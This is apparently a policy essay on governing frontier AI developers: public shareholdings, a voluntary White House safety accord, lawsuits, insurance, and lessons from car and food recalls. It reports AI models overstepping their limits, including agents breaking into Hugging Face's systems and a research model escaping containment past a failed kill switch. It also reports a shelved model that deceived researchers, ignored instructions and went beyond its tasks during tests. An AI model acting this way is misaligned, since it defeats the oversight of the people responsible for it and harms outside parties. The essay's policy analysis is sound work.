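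The findings in Sanders' bill list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This overstates their support. Anthropic has floated national funds with stakes in AI as a policy option, while the quotation from Musk is about the government sending people cheques and doesn't mention ownership. None of the quotations endorses a 50 per cent stake or public directors.

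### Intel as the template

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows what terms the government has accepted. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes a deal worth $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or about $20.47 each. The government used $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a related programme for secure chips, so it committed no new money. Intel already expected to receive these funds if it met certain conditions, so in effect it gave up shares to get much of the money sooner and with fewer obligations.

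The Commerce Department's Intel shares are ordinary shares with a voting restriction, though press reports sometimes call them non-voting. The department has to vote with Intel's board, except where the law forbids it or where a proposal would breach the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It gets no board seat and no special right to information, according to Intel's press release, which Hartware republished.

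The deal also includes warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Intel's shares closed at $93.74 on 27 October 2026, according to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). At that price, the government would pay about $17.7 billion less than the extra shares were worth, at the expense of Intel's other owners, so Intel has a strong reason to keep the foundry. A passive shareholder in an AI developer could influence releases in the same way, for example with a warrant that took effect if the company launched a model against its testers' advice.

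At the October price, the original shares were worth about $40.6 billion, more than four times what the government paid. Supporters of AI stakes can cite this gain, but it is weak evidence of what AI developers' shares will return, because it comes from a single holding bought before a boom in chip shares. Intel is also a poor guide to how the government would acquire AI shares. The government had unpaid grants to convert into Intel shares, whereas 5 per cent of Anthropic would cost about $48 billion unless the company donated the shares or Congress took them as a tax.

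The Commerce Department has since made similar but smaller deals. Ehsan reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute counts 40 federal stakes, completed or announced, and that no agency publishes an official list. Stakes in the leading AI companies would still be the first that the federal government had taken directly in an industry's most dominant firms, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

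### Effects on a developer's choices

Like the passive stake in the worked example, a 5 per cent stake on Intel's terms would not by itself change when a developer releases a model or how much it spends on safety. It would make the managers more secure, because the government would normally vote with the board, making it harder for other shareholders to overrule them, whether those shareholders want more testing or less. The exceptions in Intel's terms could also matter, because at an AI developer they would probably leave the government free to vote against a shareholder proposal to stop military work.

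The larger effects would be on lobbying and political exposure. A developer could tell the Treasury that a recall would cost the public money. If a recall took 5 per cent off OpenAI's value, a government with the proposed stake would lose about $2.1 billion. Bessent's plan would spread that loss across millions of children's accounts, so the company could also appeal to the children's parents. The stake could also be a burden abroad. Intel, which made 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a major shareholder could bring extra regulation in other countries. An AI developer would face the same risk, and foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June might trust a partly state-owned supplier even less.

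Sanders' bill would directly affect releases. With half the votes, the fund could defeat a proposal but not pass one on its own. Boards don't usually vote on each launch, so the fund's directors would first have to get such decisions onto the agenda. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that managers gave the full $20 billion of harm a weight equal to the public's share of the votes. At 50 per cent, the developer would test for about 6.6 weeks, and the chance of a flaw at release would fall to 1.9 per cent, a better result than the 30-day check achieved. But the directors might also stop a safe model, since Sanders told reporters that they could oppose decisions likely to cause widespread job losses.

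Public shareholdings could increase or reduce safety spending. The fund's directors could approve testing that never pays for itself, without fear of a lawsuit. But raising the money would be harder, because the company would have to give the fund a free share for every new one it issued, including those for staff. If a company worth $1 trillion raised $50 billion, the new investors would get about 4.8 per cent and the fund another 4.8 per cent without paying. An AI business that had to be separated from Google would also lose the support of advertising revenue, which might make it rush releases.

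Much of the lobbying would move to the choice of commissioners. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats and the Speaker for three, so an AI company would have a strong reason to spend on congressional elections. Sanders already complains that companies' ability to spend against their opponents hinders his talks with executives.

### Objections to a public stake

Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, sees a "built-in conflict of interest" in a government regulating a company it partly owns (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). The conflict extends beyond decisions about model releases. Federal regulators are considering how much large data centres should pay towards grid upgrades, and Latitude Media points out that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to keep that amount low.

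Non-voting shares do not remove this conflict, because it comes from the income the shares produce. They also undercut the argument that owning shares gives the government control. An independent fund helps somewhat more, since the official who signs a recall would not manage the shares. But it works only if that official's superiors are willing to let the fund lose money, and a president who has promised households a yearly payment probably would not be.

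Favouritism is easier to deal with. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, told Chalfant that companies already worry about losing defence contracts to rivals in which the Pentagon holds a stake. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, fears that the government would tie itself to one company and then find that another had a better product. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as OpenAI suggests, would address both concerns for the largest companies. But start-ups would still compete against firms with a government shareholder, and the government would have an interest in the value of the whole industry, which would worsen the conflict that worries King.

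Critics on the right mostly fear that politicians will direct the companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a share in profits "inevitably" becomes a say in a company's direction. That is too strong, because state pension funds own a great deal of stock without running the companies. But the government, unlike a pension fund, can also recall products and cancel export licences. When the Intel deal was new, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute told Fortune (2025) that Intel might make impractical decisions to please Trump, such as going ahead with a long-promised factory in Ohio. Restricting the government's votes would not prevent this, since the pressure would come from its other powers.

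Any stake would also pass to the next administration, which is one reason Sacks opposes the idea, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reports that progressives are already considering how they might use the government's existing shareholdings after the 2028 election. Sanders would address this by giving commissioners five-year terms and protecting them from dismissal, but a later Congress could remove that protection and keep the shares.

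## The case for leaving control to companies, customers and courts

Some opponents of public shareholdings also reject recall powers and compulsory checks. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", which usually means that large companies shape rules to suit themselves. Adam Thierer thinks the voluntary process in the June order already amounts to "de facto licensing". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, favours a "light-touch" approach. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that delay their products.

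Supporters of leaving control to companies, customers and courts argue first that officials know less about a model than its developer does. A developer can watch a model throughout its training, while government testers may see it for only a few weeks near the end. Supporters also argue that officials with power over launches can use it to help their friends. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics of the secret August framework as worried that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A company could gain more from such a gift when officials have more power over releases, though this gift doesn't prove that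 officials favoured OpenAI.

Delay may also help foreign competitors. In his *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* of December 2025, Trump tied American leadership in AI to national security and accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze" the industry. A later White House policy framework (2026) proposes no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws. The argument about foreign competition is stronger against slowing research than against a pre-release check, because a developer can keep using a model internally during the check.

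Finally, opponents of new powers argue that the market and the courts already punish unsafe products. A business that buys AI services can insist on an audit, or on compensation if something goes wrong. The American accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC now offer a joint examination of AI agents, with new tests every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*.

But contracts protect only the people who sign them, and Hugging Face did not have to be OpenAI's customer for OpenAI's agents to break into its systems. Damage to OpenAI's reputation also seems to have been a weak punishment. In September, two months after the break-in, people were using OpenAI's newest model so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later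 that month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The valuation might have been even higher without the incident, but the incident evidently did not deter investors.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. With Warner's bill blocked in the Senate, the accord was the federal government's main response to the summer's incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal industry self-regulation.

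*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of oversight. Stan reports that the companies agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What it should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
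| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | In place by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Companies face no penalty under the accord for missing these dates, and no agency is responsible for enforcing them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. He also talked of a ten-person board to oversee safety but named no members. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models, did not sign.

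Under the timetable, the board committees should meet in January to review compliance, possibly before the auditors have finished. A committee could therefore review the company's first month relying only on the company's own staff.

Desai points out that the accord also leaves open who may serve as auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask for an audit so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict professional standards. Her objection is still sound, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

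The accord could have some legal effect even without an enforcer. If a company publicly and falsely claimed to have met its commitments, customers or investors might sue it for misleading them. A court might also treat the signatories' shared standards as evidence of what a careful developer does. Both depend on the companies writing standards specific enough to breach. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

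### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026 without a public order to do so. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next. This type of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyber abilities under the company's safety policy.

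That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires extra safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. So a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself probably influenced its behaviour. The safeguards were also expensive, as OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the policy also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

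The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch failed during the escape, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

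OpenAI was under pressure both times. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters in August that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. By early September employees had resigned, warnings from former researchers had spread widely, and Altman was talking to staff about a joint pause with rivals. Basu describes a New York Times report from later that month, according to which executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had the knowledge that opponents of regulation expect developers to have, but did not act on it in time.

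In May OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. These state and European rules make it difficult to say how a company would behave without any regulation.

The clearest example of restraint is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. During internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

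OpenAI gave up an expected improvement when it shelved the model, but it still had a new product to sell because GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier. The worked example also suggests that a developer needs little outside pressure to make such a decision. The developer in the example does no extra testing for a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, but once it knows a flaw exists, it would accept up to 20 weeks of delay to avoid the $1 billion loss. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that a developer will hold back a model it knows to be unsafe, but weaker evidence that developers search hard enough for flaws they don't yet know about.

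On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It would like these documents to become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases for training cover the internal stage that a check at release misses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case is easier to challenge than a general assurance, but it is of limited use if only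 the company that wrote it judges it.

OpenAI itself does not think voluntary action is enough. In September its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company has also argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Sacks's suspicion of rules that large companies ask for is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with trusting those same companies to regulate themselves.

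### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. As of July, Anthropic had also judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low.

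METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

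A self-assessment that depends on models' limited abilities will become less reliable as models improve. If the company's methods can't detect the change, it could keep reporting a low risk in good faith after the risk had risen. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers and investors, who could read only the public version, had less reason to doubt the monitoring.

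The review also somewhat supports the case for voluntary oversight, since METR published serious criticism even though no law forced Anthropic to accept an outside evaluator. An auditor under the September accord could do similar work if it had the same access and freedom to publish, but the accord doesn't guarantee either. METR also had no power to make Anthropic change anything.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

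Courts can restrict how AI developers operate. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Florida had sued the company in September. States that win such cases can often obtain money and a court order that changes how a company operates. Such an order could restrict a developer almost as much as a regulator would, but a judge would first have to hear the developer's defence.

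California's case was about three weeks old in early December. Large civil cases often take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved by the time this one ends, but the case can still affect its decisions now. If California has to show that the attack was foreseeable, internal warnings that executives ignored could become important evidence. That gives managers a reason to take the next warning seriously, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. Similarly, a safety case can help a developer show that it was careful, but may also list the risks it decided to accept.

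People who want to leave safety to the courts also have to decide what to do about state law. Both of these actions come from states, and the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress also removed older state rules on negligence or consumer protection, it would weaken the lawsuits that are supposed to make new regulation unnecessary.

### Harm that courts cannot recover, and insurance

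The Hugging Face break-in is an unusually easy case for liability, because investigators could trace it to OpenAI's agents. In the worked example, the developer pays for only a twentieth of the harm, mostly because victims can't trace the rest, and it does no extra testing. If victims could recover damages for half of the harm, the developer's expected loss from a flaw would rise to $10 billion and it would test for 6.4 weeks. The combined cost of delay and expected harm would then be about $0.72 billion, less than the $0.90 billion under a compulsory 30-day check. Rules that made developers keep usage logs and report serious incidents could therefore make lawsuits far more effective, without giving officials any power over releases.

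Courts could instead make the few developers that are found liable pay more. If only one case in 20 succeeds, damages would have to be 20 times the harm to give the right incentive. For a flaw that does $20 billion of harm, damages would be $400 billion, about three times what Anthropic has on hand. No award of damages can properly deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

Insurance can help with that last problem. An insurer can pay victims after the developer's money runs out, and it can demand audits or charge careless developers more. But an insurer bases its premium on what the developer might have to pay, not on all the harm the model might do. In the worked example, a fair premium would be $100 million for an untested model and $37 million after four weeks of testing. The developer would save $63 million on insurance but lose $200 million through delay, so it would still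 release the model at once.

A company that could escape the largest claims through bankruptcy has little reason to buy enough insurance. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear power. US reactor operators must carry private cover and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, in exchange for a limit on their liability. To create a similar rule for AI, a legislature would have to set a minimum level of cover that insurers could provide.

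## Does the threat of recall make firms careful or secretive?

A government that wants to recall a model needs to find out what the developer knows about it, as insurers and courts do. Supporters of recall powers expect a company that could lose its product to look harder for flaws before release. Critics expect recalls to punish the company that looks hardest and reports what it finds, while a competitor that looks less keeps selling. In the worked example, the threat of recall leads to 2.8 weeks of testing, but the developer does no testing if it can avoid most recalls by disclosing less. Most of the evidence about real companies comes from carmakers, because American records of car recalls go back to 1966.

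### What a recall costs shareholders

A recall power can make a company more careful only if recalls are costly to it. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) concluded that they are very costly. The paper used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price that movements in the wider market would predict. Carmakers lost an average of 2.48 per cent of their value over the 11 trading days around a recall, according to *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018). *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) reports that this loss was about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. Investors apparently expected lawsuits or lost customers as well as the repair bill.

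Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same data and found a much smaller effect. Some recalls had come so close together that either could have caused a fall in the share price. After they corrected the classification and removed the overlapping recalls, 29 of the 63 remained. The average loss was 0.31 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only one recall had a significant effect on its own.

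Stephan's own study, an undergraduate thesis, covers 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles. Share prices rose by an average of 0.3 per cent, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average loss of 2.48 per cent but not one of 0.31 per cent.

These estimates differ enough to change how much testing a recall power would encourage. The table applies each estimate to a developer worth $965 billion, using the worked example's 50 per cent chance that a flaw leads to a recall.

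| Study | Recalls | Average change in share price | Loss to the developer | Extra testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.48% | $23.9 billion | 7.5 weeks |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of the same recalls | −0.31% | $3.0 billion | 6 days |
| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.3% | None | None |

The later studies are more convincing on the size of the average reaction, but a small reaction doesn't prove that recalls are cheap. As Stephan points out, the share price may already have reflected investors' expectations of recalls. Car recalls also differ from AI recalls in that a carmaker has already been paid for the cars it repairs, while a developer loses subscription income until its model returns.

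Jovanovic thinks recalls should cost firms more. Using data on makers of transport equipment from 1978 to 2007, he estimates that even a loss of twelve times the direct cost is too small to make firms as careful as they should be. He recommends a recall tax worth about 60 per cent of an average firm's value, offset by a regular subsidy. But his model assumes the public sees every defect, so a firm can't escape the tax by keeping quiet. In practice, a tax that large would give firms a strong reason to hide defects.

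### Learning from recalls

In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) compared the effects of voluntary recalls with those of recalls forced by the regulator, using all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. Voluntary recalls led to a larger fall in later forced recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to shallower learning by companies that acted under orders, although the effect differed between specialists and carmakers with a broad range of models.

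This supports critics who expect a company under orders to become defensive. However, a carmaker can reduce its forced recalls without building better cars, by recalling faulty ones before the regulator steps in. Drivers still benefit from getting repairs sooner, but learning to recall earlier is different from learning to prevent faults. Companies that recall voluntarily may also have been better run to begin with. Voluntary recalls in this industry are rarely free of pressure, because carmakers know the regulator could order one.

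Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, are more encouraging about recalls in general. They analysed 459 observations of 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011, each covering one make in one year. Larger recalls were followed by fewer recalls and fewer injuries, partly because the cars became more reliable. Fewer recalls could also mean that companies got better at hiding defects, but injuries are much harder to hide, so the fall in injuries is better evidence of care. Some of that fall may only reflect a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

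Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, studied road safety directly. Their accident records covered different drivers in each period, so they grouped drivers by vehicle model and followed each model over time. When a model's recall rate rose by 10 per cent, its accidents fell by 0.78 to 1.6 per cent. Recalls for hazardous defects had a larger effect. The effect was also stronger for accidents that injured people than for those that only damaged property, as one would expect if the recalls fixed dangerous faults.

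Car models had fewer accidents in the years after a recall if more of their owners had brought them in for repair. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the repairs themselves, so the finding is weak evidence on whether carmakers became more careful. It is still encouraging for recalls of hosted AI models, because the developer can repair the model for every user at once.

### Delayed recalls

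A company that intends to recall a product can still choose when. Researchers led by Kaitlin Wowak found that 73 per cent of the 3,117 American car recalls they examined from 1966 to 2013 came in clusters, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. A typical cluster began after 16 days without any recalls and lasted 34 days. The first company in a cluster suffered a share-price penalty up to 67 per cent larger than the penalties for those that followed. The longer the industry had gone without a recall, the larger the first company's penalty.

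Wowak's team concludes that carmakers wait, perhaps unconsciously, for another firm to announce a recall first. Shared parts may also explain some of the clustering of recalls, since Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) trace 47 per cent of the car recalls in their data to suppliers. One faulty component could force several carmakers to recall cars at about the same time.

Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, offers evidence of delay that shared parts can't explain. Carmakers with long-term debt to refinance put off large safety recalls so that lenders would not hear the bad news first. The debt was due by the end of the financial year in which the carmaker began making the vehicles. Because the companies had borrowed the money long before, the defect is unlikely to have determined when the debt came due. Xie also found that the regulator did not time its investigations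 around the same debts.

An AI developer that is about to raise money has a similar motive to hide problems. Anthropic got its models back while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a new security problem then could have cost it far more than usual. But securities law discourages secrecy, because a company that hides a serious problem from people buying its shares may have to compensate them later.

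### The General Motors ignition switch

The best-known case of concealment involves an ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could disable the front airbags.

Before the switch went into production in 2002, GM's engineers knew that it fell short of the company's own specification, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The engineer in charge approved it anyway. After customers and journalists reported sudden stalls in 2004 and 2005, GM decided that stalling was not a safety problem. It rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and told the public that the switch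 was safe.

In 2009 a supplier sent GM a report showing that the Cobalt's airbags would not work unless the key was in the "run" position, according to Friedman's *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014). By the spring of 2012, GM's investigators had connected the ignition switch with fatal crashes, and some supervisors and company lawyers knew about it. GM had to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, but took about 20 months. Staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process. For about a year of that time, dealers went on selling used cars with GM's assurance that the ignition systems met all safety standards.

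NHTSA looked at airbag failures in the Cobalt in 2007 and 2010, but each time it decided it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NHTSA could not use its recall power because it lacked information that GM had.

GM had also trained its staff to be careful about what they wrote. Slides from a January 2008 training session are attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement between the regulator and the company. They list words to avoid in reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "serious" and "problem", as well as "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus". GM suggested replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter". It had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34 per cent contained inappropriate language. One example was a driver's comment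 that their family now refused to ride in the vehicle.

Some of this was reasonable advice. "Windshield wipers did not work properly", followed by details of when they stopped, helps an engineer more than "scary for the customer". But the slides also showed how lawyers had used a DaimlerChrysler manager's memo against the company at a trial, so the advice was clearly meant partly to avoid lawsuits. Friedman, then running NHTSA, said engineers needed the discouraged words to warn their superiors. The words also matter legally, because a carmaker's duty to report begins when it decides a defect is related to safety.

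The same training session that taught GM's engineers not to write "defect" also contains evidence that recalls made the company more careful about roof linings. Earlier slides explained what had gone wrong in recent recalls. Two of these covered about 67,000 sport utility vehicles and 122,000 Cobalts whose roof linings might not protect an occupant's head well enough. GM responded by tightening its own limit for a single head-impact test from 867 to 680 on the relevant injury scale.

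GM finally began its recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. The death count depends on the standard of proof. When prosecutors announced their settlement in September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries, and the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* linked the switch to at least 169 deaths.

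GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. Without that cap, the penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle could have reached $15 billion. GM also paid $900 million to settle the criminal case and set aside $575 million for most of the civil lawsuits. That comes to at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $690 per recalled vehicle, not counting payments to victims through a separate compensation programme. Prosecutors had charged no employees when they announced the settlement.

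If GM had foreseen a bill of $690 a car, it would have spent a dollar on the keys. This suggests that its failure was only partly a calculated decision to keep quiet. In 2005 its engineers had misclassified the stalling and saw no danger, so a larger penalty would not have influenced them. The delay after 2012 is harder to excuse, because by then the staff involved knew of the danger. Prosecutors say the staff delayed the recall until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem. An AI developer could easily make both mistakes, first treating a model's odd behaviour as a quirk and then, once it understood the danger, waiting for a complete explanation before telling anyone.

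### Duties to report and protection for reporters

The five-day deadline for carmakers runs only from when the company decides that a safety defect exists, so the company can postpone the deadline by postponing the decision. At GM, one committee recommended a recall in December 2013, but the executives who had the final say met on 17 December without agreeing to report the defect and did not meet again until 31 January. NHTSA's consent order barred GM from delaying such meetings on the grounds that it had not yet found a defect's exact cause or a remedy. For a year GM also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue that its investigators were considering, so the regulator no longer had to wait for GM to call something a defect.

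Under American rules on consumer goods, the reporting period starts earlier. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product could be seriously hazardous. Under the commission's Fast Track programme, if a company reports a problem and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days, officials don't make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. Companies value this because plaintiffs could use such a finding against them. The public gets a faster recall but a less complete official record of what was wrong.

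Makers of drugs and medical devices have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they first learned of a defect and when they began the recall. Wowak recommends the same rule for cars, so that the regulator could measure how long each company waited. A company could give a false date, but that is riskier than staying silent, because an old email could expose the lie.

Aviation goes further and protects the people who report. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. It removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence for it, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA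 runs the scheme because it has no power to punish anybody, so pilots have less reason to distrust it. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines can usually avoid a fine if they promptly disclose a violation and fix its cause.

These protections suit common mistakes that rarely cause harm by themselves, and are much less suited to a GM executive who knows about several deaths. The government gave GM some credit for cooperating, and agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the terms. But GM earned that credit by handing over documents after the recall had begun, which gives other companies a reason to cooperate once caught but little reason to come forward sooner.

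### The food regulator's recall power

Until January 2011, the FDA could only ask companies to recall most foods. Congress then gave it the power to order recalls, but the agency must first give the company a chance to act voluntarily. It can issue an order only if there is a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or lacks a required allergen warning, and that it will cause serious harm or death.

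The FDA issued its first mandatory food recall order in April 2018, more than seven years after gaining the power to do so. The order covered a company's salmonella-contaminated products made from kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. The agency had started the process twice in 2013, over pet treats and a dietary supplement, and both companies then recalled their products without an order. Food companies meanwhile carried out hundreds of voluntary recalls a year.

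One explanation is that companies act voluntarily because they know an order would follow. This would be the best outcome for a regulator, since Haunschild and Rhee found evidence that companies learn more from recalls they choose to make. However, before 2011 the FDA could already warn the public or ask a court to seize the goods, and most food companies agreed to recalls. The new power may therefore have changed little.

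The power to order recalls also did not make every recall quick. In 2016 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department warned that the FDA had no effective way of making companies start recalls promptly. In one case, a company recalled its nut butter 165 days after the FDA found contamination. A regulator that relies on voluntary action needs a deadline after which it issues an order.

### Hosted models and outside researchers

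A developer can repair a hosted model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so it should be more willing than a carmaker to admit a flaw. If officials accept such repairs instead of withdrawing the whole model, the developer loses little by disclosing the flaw.

But easy repairs are also easy to hide. A developer can fix a model overnight without telling anyone that it was ever dangerous, so victims never learn what happened and other developers don't check for the same flaw. GM did something similar in 2006, when an engineer approved a stronger ignition switch without changing its part number. This later made it harder for investigators to work out why newer cars had fewer problems.

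Outsiders can find many of an AI model's flaws without the developer's help. Anyone with an account can try to get round a model's safeguards and show others that the method works, whereas NHTSA had to work out the cause of rare and complicated crashes. In the worked example, this limits how far the developer can reduce its chance of recall by keeping quiet. It also gives developers a good reason to welcome reports from researchers, since a flaw reported privately is less damaging than one reported in the news.

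Outsiders are far less likely to discover what happens inside a company. They can't see a model deceive its developer in a training run, or read the staff's internal messages about it. Recall powers will therefore probably make developers fairly open about jailbreaks but could make them more secretive about dangerous behaviour that only their own staff have seen. Such behaviour may be a better guide than jailbreaks to how later, more capable models will act.

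Reporting duties only partly cover this gap. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But it mostly defines incidents as actual harm, theft of model weights that leads to injury, or models deceiving their developers outside tests designed to provoke deception. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found, with no known victims, would probably not count as an incident.

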